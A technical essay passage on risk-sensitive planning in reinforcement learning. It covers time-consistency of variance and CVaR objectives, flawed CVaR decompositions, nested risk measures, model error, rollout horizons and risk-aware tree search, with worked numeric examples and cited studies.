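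When the objective is a plain sum of rewards, past rewards add the same amount to every plan, so forgetting them does no harm. Over three days in the workshop, starting with a good machine, the best fixed list is "run, run, run", with an average total of 9.9. A closed-loop rule that services the machine on the second morning if it is worn, and runs it otherwise, earns 10.3. A planner that considers only fixed lists but replans every morning also earns 10.3, because it switches to "service, run" when it finds the machine worn.

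Replanning does not always recover everything an open-loop planner loses. Suppose the agent in the two-step example could decline to take part and receive a guaranteed score of −0.18. An open-loop planner expects −0.2 from taking part, so it declines. A closed-loop planner takes part, because its estimate accounts for being able to choose the second action after seeing the first reward.

### Why variance and CVaR need more than past rewards

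The expected value of a trajectory score f is an average over all possible trajectories. The agent's actions after a first reward of 1 don't affect its score after a first reward of −1, so the best overall plan is also the best plan in each case. An agent that remembers its past rewards will therefore still consider that plan best later on. This holds for every f, as long as the end of the task stays fixed.

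Variance and CVaR depend on how outcomes compare with one another, including outcomes that can no longer happen. In Bowling and colleagues' two-step example, the first reward is 0 or 1, and the best plan under a variance penalty is to choose the other value next, so that the total is always 1. After a first reward of 1, an agent that recalculates the variance no longer counts the case where the first reward was 0. It finds zero variance whichever reward it chooses, so it takes another 1 and abandons its plan, even though it remembers its first reward.

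CVaR can also make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a fair coin gives a reward of 100 on heads. On tails, the agent chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble that gives −5 or 15 with equal probability. Its CVaR objective is the average over the worst half of outcomes. Before the toss, the worst half is everything that follows tails, so the gamble scores 5 and the safe option 0, and the agent plans to gamble. If the agent recalculates the worst half after tails, the gamble scores −5, so it takes the safe 0 instead.

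To stay with its plan, the agent has to keep a number it fixed at the start. This number is the target m around which it measures deviations for variance, and the starting stock c0 for CVaR. With c0 = −15 in the coin example, the agent minimises its average shortfall below 15. After tails, the shortfall is 10 for the gamble and 15 for the safe option, so it gambles as planned.

An agent that keeps to its plan can look perverse. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a decision-maker with unexpectedly large early rewards may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small. One of their examples of where mean-variance objectives matter is a fund manager judged on the mean and variance of a year's return. Under that objective, a manager far ahead in October might have reason to lose money in November. An agent that recalculated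 the variance in October would behave more sensibly, so its inconsistency with the earlier plan is partly a sign that the original objective was wrong.

A limit on variance can also make the agent abandon its plan. In an example from the same paper, the limit is 0.5, and one action has a mean and variance of 0 while another has a mean and variance of 1. The agent can meet the limit by taking the second action with a probability of 25%, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.44. But if the random draw selects the second action and the agent checks the limit again, it finds a variance of 1 and rejects the action.

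### How hard mean-variance planning is

Even an agent that would keep to the best mean-variance plan may be unable to find it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most v. No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.

Their proof takes the old puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a decision process. Half the time, the process ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise the agent meets the numbers one by one and chooses whether to add or subtract each. The variance is zero only if the total is 0 in this case too, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. The agent can reach 0 with 3, 5 and 8, because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, but not with 3, 5 and 9.

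A planner that samples rollouts can calculate the variance of any candidate, but with 40 numbers there are about a trillion ways to choose the signs. A total of 1 instead of 0 may be good enough in practice, since it gives a variance of only 0.25.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also describe exact and approximate algorithms whose running time depends on the size of the numbers. If every reward is a whole number from −10 to 10, the total over 50 steps has only 1,001 possible values, so an agent can keep track of it. For policies that depend only on the time and the current state, the problem stays hard even with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Such an agent may reach the same state by several routes with different totals, and must use one rule for all of them. Remembering the running total therefore improves the best achievable result and makes it easier to find. In 2025, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm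 for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* still described the general problem as lacking an efficient approach.

### A shortcut for CVaR that fails

Running totals can take many values, so researchers looked for a way to optimise CVaR with less memory. A popular method, which Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, tracks a risk level instead. This is the fraction of worst outcomes that the agent should consider from now on, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the coin example it starts at 50%. After tails it rises to 100%, because everything that can still happen belongs to the original worst half. The agent then maximises the plain average and gambles, as it had planned.

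Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can fail no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, a fair coin leads either to a guaranteed reward of 10 or to a choice between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with 40% probability and 100 otherwise. The objective is again the average over the worst half of outcomes.

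If the agent plays safe, the worst half of outcomes is all zeros, so the score is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50s, which make up 20% of all outcomes, and 10s, which make up another 30%, so the score is −14. The best possible score is therefore 0, but the method computes 4.

CVaR can be calculated as a game against an imaginary opponent, who decides what share z of the worst half comes from the state with the choice. The agent should fix its action before the opponent picks the z that makes that action look worst. The error arises because the method lets the opponent pick z first and the agent respond.

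| Opponent's z | Score of safe option | Score of gamble | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The safe option's lowest score is 0, at z = 100%, and the gamble's is −14, at z = 40%. If the agent could respond to z, the opponent's best choice would be 60%, which gives a score of 4. But a real agent never sees z, so no policy can achieve that score.

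When the policy is fixed, the agent has nothing to choose, so the order of the two steps makes no difference and the calculation is correct. Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the error for this reason. They also show that a similar method works for value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst fraction, because both steps are then maximisations and can be done in either order. The flaw affects several published algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles, but not methods that track accumulated rewards, as the stock does.

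Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the method never underestimates a deterministic policy's true CVaR, so any error is optimistic. They also construct a process in which no single policy based on the state and the risk level is best for every starting risk level. They advise training a separate policy for each target risk level.

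A planner with rollouts avoids this mistake because it can calculate CVaR directly from each plan's simulated total rewards. It still has to store its original target and use it when it replans.

### Keeping the first plan

The most direct remedy is to compute a closed-loop plan once and follow it to the end. This works for any objective, including variance and CVaR, because the agent never replans. But the plan must specify an action for every situation that might arise, so a planner that only produces lists of actions would lose the benefit of reacting to events if it used this remedy. The agent also gives up a main advantage of model-predictive control, which is that replanning corrects for things the model failed to predict.

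The evidence that commitment helps is fairly good for trained policies, which can cover many situations. In the Atari comparison in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, agents that kept their original hyperbolic objective usually did better than agents that restarted it at every step. The mean improvement was 40%, more than twice the median, so a few games had very large gains. In a further test, the restarting agent also received the elapsed time but still did worse, which suggests that the benefit came from keeping the objective and not merely from knowing the time.

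These results concern agents whose designers had already decided that the first objective was right. Commitment is harder to justify when the person or organisation in charge changes. *Being serious about non-commitment* points out that a government may have to leave its plan to its successors, who will not carry it out unless it found a way to bind them. Records of how often owners change a robot's goals during a task, and whether they regret it, would help show how much commitment owners want.

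An agent that cannot bind its later decisions can still predict them and look for a plan that it will not want to abandon. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls such an agent sophisticated. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. The agent can take a reward of 4 now, which its present weights value at 8, or move on and choose between two reward sequences at the next step. It now values those sequences at 9 and 5, but at the next step it will prefer the one it now values at 5. A sophisticated agent predicts this change and takes the 4, whereas a naive agent moves on, expecting the sequence it values at 9, and ends up choosing the other.

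Lattimore and Hutter prove that a plan of this kind always exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. In their example of the growing prize, an agent that looks two steps ahead can adopt the rule "take it on even steps" or "take it on odd steps". Waiting at the first step is worthwhile if the agent will take the prize at the second. Otherwise, the first step is its only chance within the window, so it takes the 1/2. The agent has no reason to deviate from either rule, but the even-step rule earns 2/3 and the odd-step rule earns 1/2. The agent also has to know exactly how its objective will change.

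### Carrying past rewards into the score

A planner that replans can also record the rewards it has received and put them in front of the simulated ones before it calculates f. This takes almost no extra computation and makes every trajectory score time-consistent in a task with a fixed end. For variance or CVaR, the planner must also choose m or c0 well at the start and store it.

Past rewards can come to determine the score. If an owner maximises the lowest reward of the whole year, a second breakdown would not lower the score any further, so after the first one the planner will run a worn machine as readily as service it. If the owner would still want to avoid breakdowns, the yearly minimum was the wrong objective. Adding up the lowest reward of each calendar month would restore the incentive to avoid breakdowns at the start of every month, and the planner would remain consistent because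 the months have fixed dates.

There is little evidence on how much this remedy helps in practice. In the two-step example, memory raises the score by only 0.05. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* reports slightly better results than an earlier method without such a memory, but that comparison used deterministic environments, where a fixed plan loses nothing. A better test would give two planners the same model and search in a random environment, let only one include past rewards in its score, and compare f over complete episodes. If the difference were small in realistic tasks, designers could reasonably leave past rewards out.

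### Objectives built one step at a time

Nested risk measures avoid the problem by replacing the objective with one that splits at every step. Instead of applying CVaR once to the total, the agent works backwards and applies it to the next step's values,

V(s) = r + CVaR[V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the average. The agent prefers the same action whether it chooses in advance or when the time comes, because V depends only on future rewards and raising any of the next step's values can never lower the current value. In the coin example, the agent plans before the toss to take the safe 0 after tails, and it keeps to that plan. However, it has given up the plan that scored 5 on the original objective.

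Nesting also makes the agent more cautious as the number of steps grows. Suppose a fair coin pays 0 or 10, and the agent tosses it ten times. The worst half of the possible totals averages about 38. The nested measure takes the worst half of each toss, which is 0, so it values the whole sequence at 0, a total with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Dividing the same risk into smaller steps can therefore change the agent's behaviour. Undiscounted exponential utility is an exception, because applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it once to the total.

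Recursive utility, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in the 1980s, also works one step at a time. Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to train trading agents. With a for the aversion to risk, the agent first converts tomorrow's uncertain value into a certain equivalent,

CE = (E[V(s′)^(1−a)])^(1/(1−a)),

and then combines it with today's consumption C:

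V(s) = [(1 − β) C^ρ + β CE^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here β acts as the discount factor, and ρ controls how willing the agent is to accept less today for more tomorrow. If tomorrow's value is 50 or 150 with equal probability, the average is 100, but the certainty equivalent at a = 2 is 75. With C = 100, β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, today's value is about 77. A designer can therefore set the agent's dislike of uncertain outcomes separately from its dislike of outcomes that vary over time, which is impossible with a single utility function summed over time.

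Chang used PPO to train agents on prices of 110 South Korean ETFs and compared three objectives over ten splits of the data into training and test periods.

| Objective | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of returns | 1.22 | 12.3% | −6.5% |
| Mean-variance reward at each step | 1.43 | 13.7% | −3.7% |
| Recursive utility | 2.07 | 10.4% | 8.2% |

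Recursive utility came first on all three measures, but each division had only one training run, and the Sharpe ratios varied by more than 1 between divisions. Investing equal amounts in every ETF did better still, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 to 2.7. Oddly, the first two objectives show an average loss despite a clearly positive average Sharpe ratio.

The comparison doesn't measure the value of time consistency, because the discounted sum is time-consistent too. A relevant test would compare an agent that uses a nested or recursive objective with one that recalculates ordinary CVaR or variance at every step. It would also need a criterion for judging the results. If an investor cares about the worst 5% of final totals, a nested measure is a substitute for that goal, and is worth using only if it achieves a better CVaR than the agent that recalculates. If a fund has to satisfy a new group of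 clients every month, each concerned only with future returns, the nested measure's caution at every step may be closer to what the fund wants.

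## Whether rollouts are accurate and long enough

A planner can calculate any of these objectives, but only from the rewards its model predicts and only as far ahead as it simulates. An owner who wants the highest total reward over a year in the workshop needs 365 days of predictions. Most planners stop much earlier and add a learned value for the rest, which limits the objectives they can use. Longer rollouts would remove that limit, but they depend more heavily on the model.

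### The objective inside a terminal value

When a rollout of H steps ends in state s_H, the usual score is

r1 + γ r2 + ... + γ^(H−1) rH + γ^H V(s_H).

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* uses this score, as does the TD-MPC family of planners for simulated robots. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, builds on BMPC, a member of that family that simulates only three steps before adding V. If γ is 0.99, the three simulated rewards carry about 3% of the total weight and V carries the other 97%. A designer could score the three rewards by their minimum or their spread, but the planner would still mostly maximize an expected discounted sum.

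Suppose an owner wants the largest undiscounted total reward over the next 100 days, but the agent learned V with γ = 0.9. One rollout ends in a state that yields a reward of 10 a day for ten days and nothing afterwards. Another ends in a state that yields 6 a day for all 100 days. Their discounted values are about 65 and 60, so the planner prefers the first state, although its total is 100 and the other's is 600. As with any change of γ, the planner can't convert the 65 into 100 without the original rewards.

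A mean value also hides risk. If the owner services the workshop machine whenever it is worn, the discounted return from a good machine has a variance of 10.5 at γ = 0.9. A planner that adds V to each rollout and takes the variance of the results gets less:

| Days simulated | Variance the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 9.3 |
| No limit | 10.5 |

The calculation includes the variation in the simulated rewards and in the state where each rollout ends, but V replaces all later rewards with their average. The variance this leaves out equals γ^(2H) times the average variance still to come, so longer rollouts reduce it. Without discounting, that factor is 1 and the planner leaves out all of the later variance. For example, it would treat a final state that guarantees a later reward of 20 the same as one that gives 0 or 40 with equal probability.

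A learned distribution of returns can fill this gap. The planner samples a later return for each rollout's final state and adds it to the simulated rewards, which recovers the 10.5 in the example. But the distribution describes the returns of one policy. If that policy maximises the average return, the planner evaluates rollouts as if the agent will stop avoiding risk after step H. A distribution of total returns also doesn't contain the lowest later reward or the later drawdown, so an agent with those objectives would have to learn something else about each state.

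The simplest case is a task short enough for the rollouts to reach its end. For a fund that trades monthly and reports once a year, rollouts need at most 12 steps and no terminal value. In an endless task with discounting, the planner can simulate until the total weight on later rewards is small, but this may take many steps. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *γ-Models*, calculated that a model predicting one step at a time needs 299 steps to cover 95% of the weight at γ = 0.99.

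Their alternative model jumps to a state at a random future time, with nearer times more likely. It learns by a kind of bootstrapping. With probability 1 − γ, its target is the real next state; otherwise, the target is a state the model predicts from that next state. By their formula, a model trained at γ = 0.95 covers the same 95% in 14 jumps. The model predicts states, not rewards, so an agent can use it with a new reward function.

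However, the jumps skip the states in between and don't show when each predicted state occurs. Janner, Mordatch and Levine argue that decisions don't require this timing, which is true for an expected discounted sum. But a planner that needs the lowest reward or the drawdown also needs the skipped states. Jumps accumulate less error from repeated prediction, but bootstrapping accumulates error during training.

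### How errors build up

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes are independent, a 50-step rollout is entirely correct with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. For 299 steps, the probability is 5%.

How much a model's errors harm planning depends on the objective. Suppose a machine actually earns 4 every day for 50 days, but on each simulated day the model has a 1% chance of predicting a breakdown that loses 10.

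| Score over 50 days | True | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 200 | 193 |
| Lowest reward | 4 | −1.5 |

The sum is only 3.5% too low, because each false breakdown affects one reward in 50. When the objective is the lowest reward, a single false breakdown determines the score of the whole rollout. Missing real breakdowns is just as serious, because it will make a dangerous plan look safe on this measure. Objectives that depend on extreme rewards therefore need a more accurate model than a sum does.

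In practice, a model's prediction errors are rarely independent. After one wrong prediction, the model continues from a state that may be unlike any in its training data, so the next prediction is often worse. If a small error in a robot's predicted position grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Errors can also disappear. For example, if servicing a workshop machine always returns it to good condition, simulating a service removes any earlier error in its predicted wear.

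Replanning from the observed state prevents errors from carrying over between plans, but errors within a rollout can still affect the first action, because the planner chooses it based on the whole rollout.

### Less data, shorter horizon

Nan Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 that a planner with an inaccurate model may do better to plan with a smaller γ than the one its designer cares about. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate the result. Let γ_eval be the discount factor for judging the agent and γ the one it plans with. If the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then with high probability it loses at most

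[1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2γε/(1 − γ)².

The first part is the most the agent can lose by neglecting distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second part is the effect of model error, which grows quickly with the planning horizon. The quantity ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of observations of each action in each state.

For γ_eval = 0.99, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about 25 steps if ε is 0.01, and about 50 steps if ε is 0.005. Halving ε takes four times as much data, so in this range the horizon that minimizes the bound roughly doubles when the data quadruples.

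These figures are far too conservative to use as settings. In a process with ten states and two actions, reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 65,000 observations of every action in every state. But the pattern also appears with little data. Khetarpal and colleagues planned in a random process of this size with 5 to 50 observations per action. With more observations, the best γ was larger and the agent lost less.

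Their own contribution concerns agents that face a series of related tasks. An owner who buys a new machine can combine its first few days of records with experience of earlier machines. The method mixes the two estimates and gives the earlier tasks a weight of

α = 1 / (σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1),

where t is the number of the current task and σ limits how far each task's probabilities can differ from a common centre. With σ = 0.1, t = 10 and 20 observations, earlier experience gets 82% of the weight. With 500 observations it gets 15%. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that their bound on the average loss falls as the agent meets more tasks and as the tasks become more alike, so the agent can plan further ahead.

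Both results concern expected discounted return, and neither gives a safe horizon for drawdown or the lowest reward. But they weaken the claim that a planner doesn't need discounting, because a designer who wants a high undiscounted total but has little data may get a better total by planning with a discount suited to the model's accuracy.

### Planners that exploit errors in learned returns

Accumulated errors also give a planner more chances for model exploitation. Evers studies this problem in planners that learn the dynamics, the rewards and V, any of which can be wrong. Instead of penalising unfamiliar behaviour, Evers tries to make the score harder to exploit, in three ways:

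- **Several models.** Four learned versions of the dynamics and two of the value function give eight estimates of each plan's return, and the planner uses their average.
- **Several depths.** When the agent acts, the planner simulates six steps instead of three. It calculates the score as if the rollout had stopped after one step, two steps and so on, and averages the six results.
- **A penalty for disagreement.** The planner subtracts β times a measure of how much the eight estimates differ. It does this only when it produces training targets for the policy, and not when it acts.

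The penalty is not applied when the agent acts, because trying an overrated plan produces data that corrects the mistake. A policy trained to imitate such a plan would carry the error into later value estimates. In a test on four tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, applying the penalty during action as well did not improve results.

In a comparison on 35 tasks, with at least three training runs each, the complete system learned faster than BMPC on the hard tasks. The evidence for its separate parts is weaker. On four tasks with six runs each, neither the extra models nor the averaging over depths clearly helped on its own. The penalty helped a humanoid robot walk, but large values of β made a simulated dog run worse. Evers used β = 10 for the humanoid tasks and turned the penalty off for the rest. Evers also leaves open whether smaller changes to the training procedure caused some of the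 overall gain.

Averaging over depths helps with model error, but it has another drawback for a designer with an unusual objective, because it gives even more weight to the discounted mean. The first simulated reward appears in all six estimates, but the sixth appears in only one, since the other five rely on V from an earlier point.

Evers proposes letting the planner choose its depth along with its actions. Suppose the same plan has these estimates:

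| Steps simulated | Estimated return | Uncertainty | Estimate minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 3 | 54 | 2 | **52** |
| 6 | 57 | 6 | 51 |

With β = 1, the planner would use three steps here, and more where its models' predictions agree for longer. Evers has tried a version of this on a single state of one task, so there is no evidence yet that it improves behaviour. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* uses a similar principle in training, giving more weight to depths at which its five models' predictions agree.

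Disagreement between models measures ignorance rather than risk. If every model predicts a coin toss between 0 and 10, the outcome is random and more data will not make it predictable. If half the models predict a certain 0 and the other half a certain 10, more data will show which half is right. The pooled rollouts look the same in both cases. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, built a planner that seeks out uncertainty more data can reduce and avoids real randomness. They found that separating the two was essential for good performance in uncertain and safety-critical tasks.

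### Right on average and wrong about risk

Some learned models describe only part of the world. MuZero, for example, trains its model only to predict rewards, values and a policy, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains. Such a model is easier to learn because it can ignore details that don't affect expected return, but some of those details may affect risk.

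Earlier researchers proved that an agent can find the policy with the highest expected return by using a model that gives the correct expected return for every policy. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) show in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee does not hold for risk-sensitive objectives.

In a simple case, at every step, action a gives a reward of 0 and action b gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. With γ = ½, the return from always choosing b is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. A model in which b always gives 0 predicts the correct expected return for every policy, which is 0.

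| Score | a | b in reality | b in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean minus variance | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |

A cautious planner should choose a, but in this model it has no reason to.

Kastner and colleagues prove that a model with correct expected returns is enough for planning only when the objective ranks policies by their mean return. They also prove that, for an objective that ignores the best fraction ε of outcomes, there is a process in which planning with such a model loses at least ε × R_max/(1 − γ) from every state, where R_max is the limit on rewards. For example, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes ignores the best 95%, so with R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99 the loss is at least 95. They constructed this process as a worst case, and the loss may be much smaller in ordinary tasks.

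A model that reproduces the whole distribution of returns for every policy is good enough for any risk measure. No practical method can learn such a model exactly, because describing a distribution may require infinitely many numbers. Kastner and colleagues therefore train the model to reproduce only statistics the designer chooses, such as the mean and variance.

This compromise makes rollouts less flexible, because the designer can choose an objective after training only from a family chosen beforehand. The family still leaves out scores that depend on the path, such as drawdown. A model could reproduce the distribution of undiscounted totals perfectly but put the rewards in the wrong order, which would make its drawdown predictions useless.

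A more general model may be worth learning even for ordinary objectives. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker and colleagues (2025) found that deterministic models can be enough to predict values accurately in agents like MuZero, but that stochastic models with well-calibrated probabilities still have an advantage.

### Rare outcomes

Even with a perfect model, the average of the worst 5% of 100 rollouts is a noisy estimate because it uses only five of them. If returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the typical error with 100 rollouts is 1 for the mean and about 2.5 for the average of the worst 5%. Reducing the second error to 1 takes about 600 rollouts per plan.

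Rare disasters are harder to estimate. Suppose a plan returns −100 with a probability of 1%, and 0 otherwise. The true average of its worst 5% of outcomes is −20. In 100 rollouts, the planner will see no disaster 37% of the time and estimate 0. It will see two or more 26% of the time and estimate −40 or worse. Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues report in *RAP* that planners for robots often underestimate risk in this way when they rely on a limited number of forecasts. The researchers therefore train the forecasting model to produce dangerous outcomes more often than they really occur, so that a small number of forecasts is more likely to include them.

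The training data may also be too small to include rare events. If a disaster has a probability of one in 1,000 per step and the agent has recorded 500 steps, there is a 61% chance that the records contain no disaster. A model that estimates probabilities by counting will then give the disaster a probability of zero, so it will never occur in a simulated rollout, however many the agent runs.

Agents that learn a policy directly face similar difficulties. Policy gradient methods for CVaR discard a large proportion of trajectories because only the worst ones count, as Mead, Costen and colleagues note in *Return Capping*. Their method keeps all the trajectories but caps their returns, so that a return of 80 counts as 50 if the cap is 50. With a suitable cap, this has the same solution as the original problem, and it consistently improved results in their tests. The difficulty of sampling rare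 outcomes therefore comes from the objective, whether or not an agent plans. A planner faces it again at each decision, whereas an agent with a trained policy faces it during training.

### Search methods that keep the spread of returns

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes and simulates promising branches more often. The usual versions store only an average return for each action, which hides risk just as a mean terminal value does.

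Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, store a distribution for each action instead. One of their algorithms, CATSO, counts how many results fall near each point on a fixed grid, while the other, PATSO, stores the results themselves. To choose the next branch, the program draws a random distribution that is plausible given the results so far and calculates its CVaR. It then adds a bonus proportional to

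N^(1/4) / n^(1/2),

where N is the number of visits to the state and n the number of times the program has tried the action there. After 10,000 visits, an action with 25 trials gets a bonus ten times as large as one with 2,500.

The bound on the error in the root's estimated value is proportional to one over the square root of the number of rollouts, so 100 times as many rollouts reduce it to a tenth. CATSO's grid also adds an error that more rollouts don't remove, and PATSO has such an error if it limits how many results it stores. At the depth limit, the target is the CVaR, rather than the mean, of the return under a fixed default policy. In tests where the safest plan differed from the one with the best average, the algorithms improved the worst results and reduced the number of catastrophes.

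The guarantee applies to nested CVaR, not to the CVaR of the total. For the total, a planner might have to consider every scenario separately. With two possible outcomes per step, even a single plan has about 10^15 scenarios over 50 steps. *Long term sequential decision making under risk* (2026) avoids listing them by solving a related problem with dynamic programming.

CATSO and PATSO need a simulator. Yassin and Wen's *RiskZero* (2026) extends risk-sensitive search to an agent that has to learn its model, and they describe it as the first system in the MuZero family to do so. RiskZero learns distributions for the rewards, the return after the end of a branch, and the return accumulated before the search began. To score a branch, it draws samples from all three, adds them up and applies the risk measure to the totals. Because the score includes past rewards and treats the return after the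 branch as a distribution instead of a mean, the design addresses two of the main objections to planning for risk.

Yassin and Wen report that RiskZero consistently outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods in tests of risk where it learned from images and in larger combinatorial tasks. They also prove that it converges to the best risk-sensitive policy among those that don't change over time. However, the method is designed for deterministic dynamics, where chance affects the rewards but not the next state. In the workshop, chance affects both. A breakdown costs 10 but also leaves the owner with a repaired machine, which makes up for part of the loss. For one day of running a worn machine, followed by the average values at γ = 0.9, the variance is 22, but a program that sampled the reward and the next state separately would get 44.

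Researchers have begun to make similar changes to planners that generate whole trajectories. Gong (2026) notes that existing diffusion planners usually ignore risk. *RS-Diffuser* guides a diffusion planner with a learned distribution of returns.

### Computing time at each decision

The number of simulated steps needed for each decision is roughly the number of candidate plans, times the steps per rollout, times the rollouts per plan, times the number of models. The block-stacking planner of Sancaktar and colleagues simulated about 11,500 steps per action with one rollout per plan. With 100 rollouts per plan to estimate risk, it would need about 1.2 million. Using five models to measure ignorance would raise this to 5.8 million, and a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would need nearly 300 million simulated steps every second. Graphics processors can simulate many rollouts at once, but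 the steps within each rollout must run in sequence, so extra processors can't remove the delay caused by a long horizon.

Evers reports training times on one A100 graphics processor for 200,000 steps in the environment:

| System | Minutes |
|---|---|
| BMPC | 45 |
| EfficientTDMPC, same number of updates per step | 47 |
| EfficientTDMPC, four times as many updates | 109 |

The extra models and depths added little time in the second row partly because Evers saved computation elsewhere. BMPC spends most of its training time rerunning its planner on old states to refresh the policy's training targets. Evers cut the number of candidates in those searches from 512 to 64 without noticeably reducing performance, and suggests that a weaker search may even be better here because it finds fewer plans that exploit errors. The times cover learning as well as acting, so they do not show how long the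 robot would wait for each decision.

An agent can also carry out several planned actions before it plans again, which *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* suggests as one way to reduce computation. Planning every fifth step cuts it by 80%, but the agent then responds more slowly to surprises.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

When a planner fails at an unusual objective, the cause may be its terminal value, its model or its search. An experiment could separate these by using tasks that end after a few hundred steps and an objective such as CVaR or drawdown. Three planners would use the same search:

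| Planner | Length of rollouts | After the last simulated step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | To the end of the task | Nothing |
| Short, with mean | 5 steps | Discounted mean value |
| Short, with distribution | 5 steps | Learned distribution suited to the objective |

Each planner would run once with the exact simulator and once with a model learned from a fixed set of records. With the exact simulator and ample computation, the full planner's lead over the short planner with a mean value would measure the score lost by relying on that terminal value. The drop in the full planner's score when it switches to the learned model would measure the loss from model error. Repeating the test with more records would show how quickly that loss shrinks.

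A fourth agent, with a memory of past rewards, would learn a policy for the same objective from the same records. The researchers should judge all four agents by that objective over real episodes. If the objective is based on the worst 5% of returns, they would need about 600 episodes per agent to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the standard deviation. They should also limit the computing time per decision and report how long each agent trained.

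Finally, the researchers would change the objective without warning. The planners could switch at once, although those using short rollouts might need a new terminal value. The trained policy would need more training. If the full planner with a learned model scored higher than the retrained policy, or came close with much less total computation, that would be strong evidence for planning with rollouts. If it scored well only with the exact simulator, the freedom to choose an objective would be useful mainly in games, logistics and other settings where people already know the rules.
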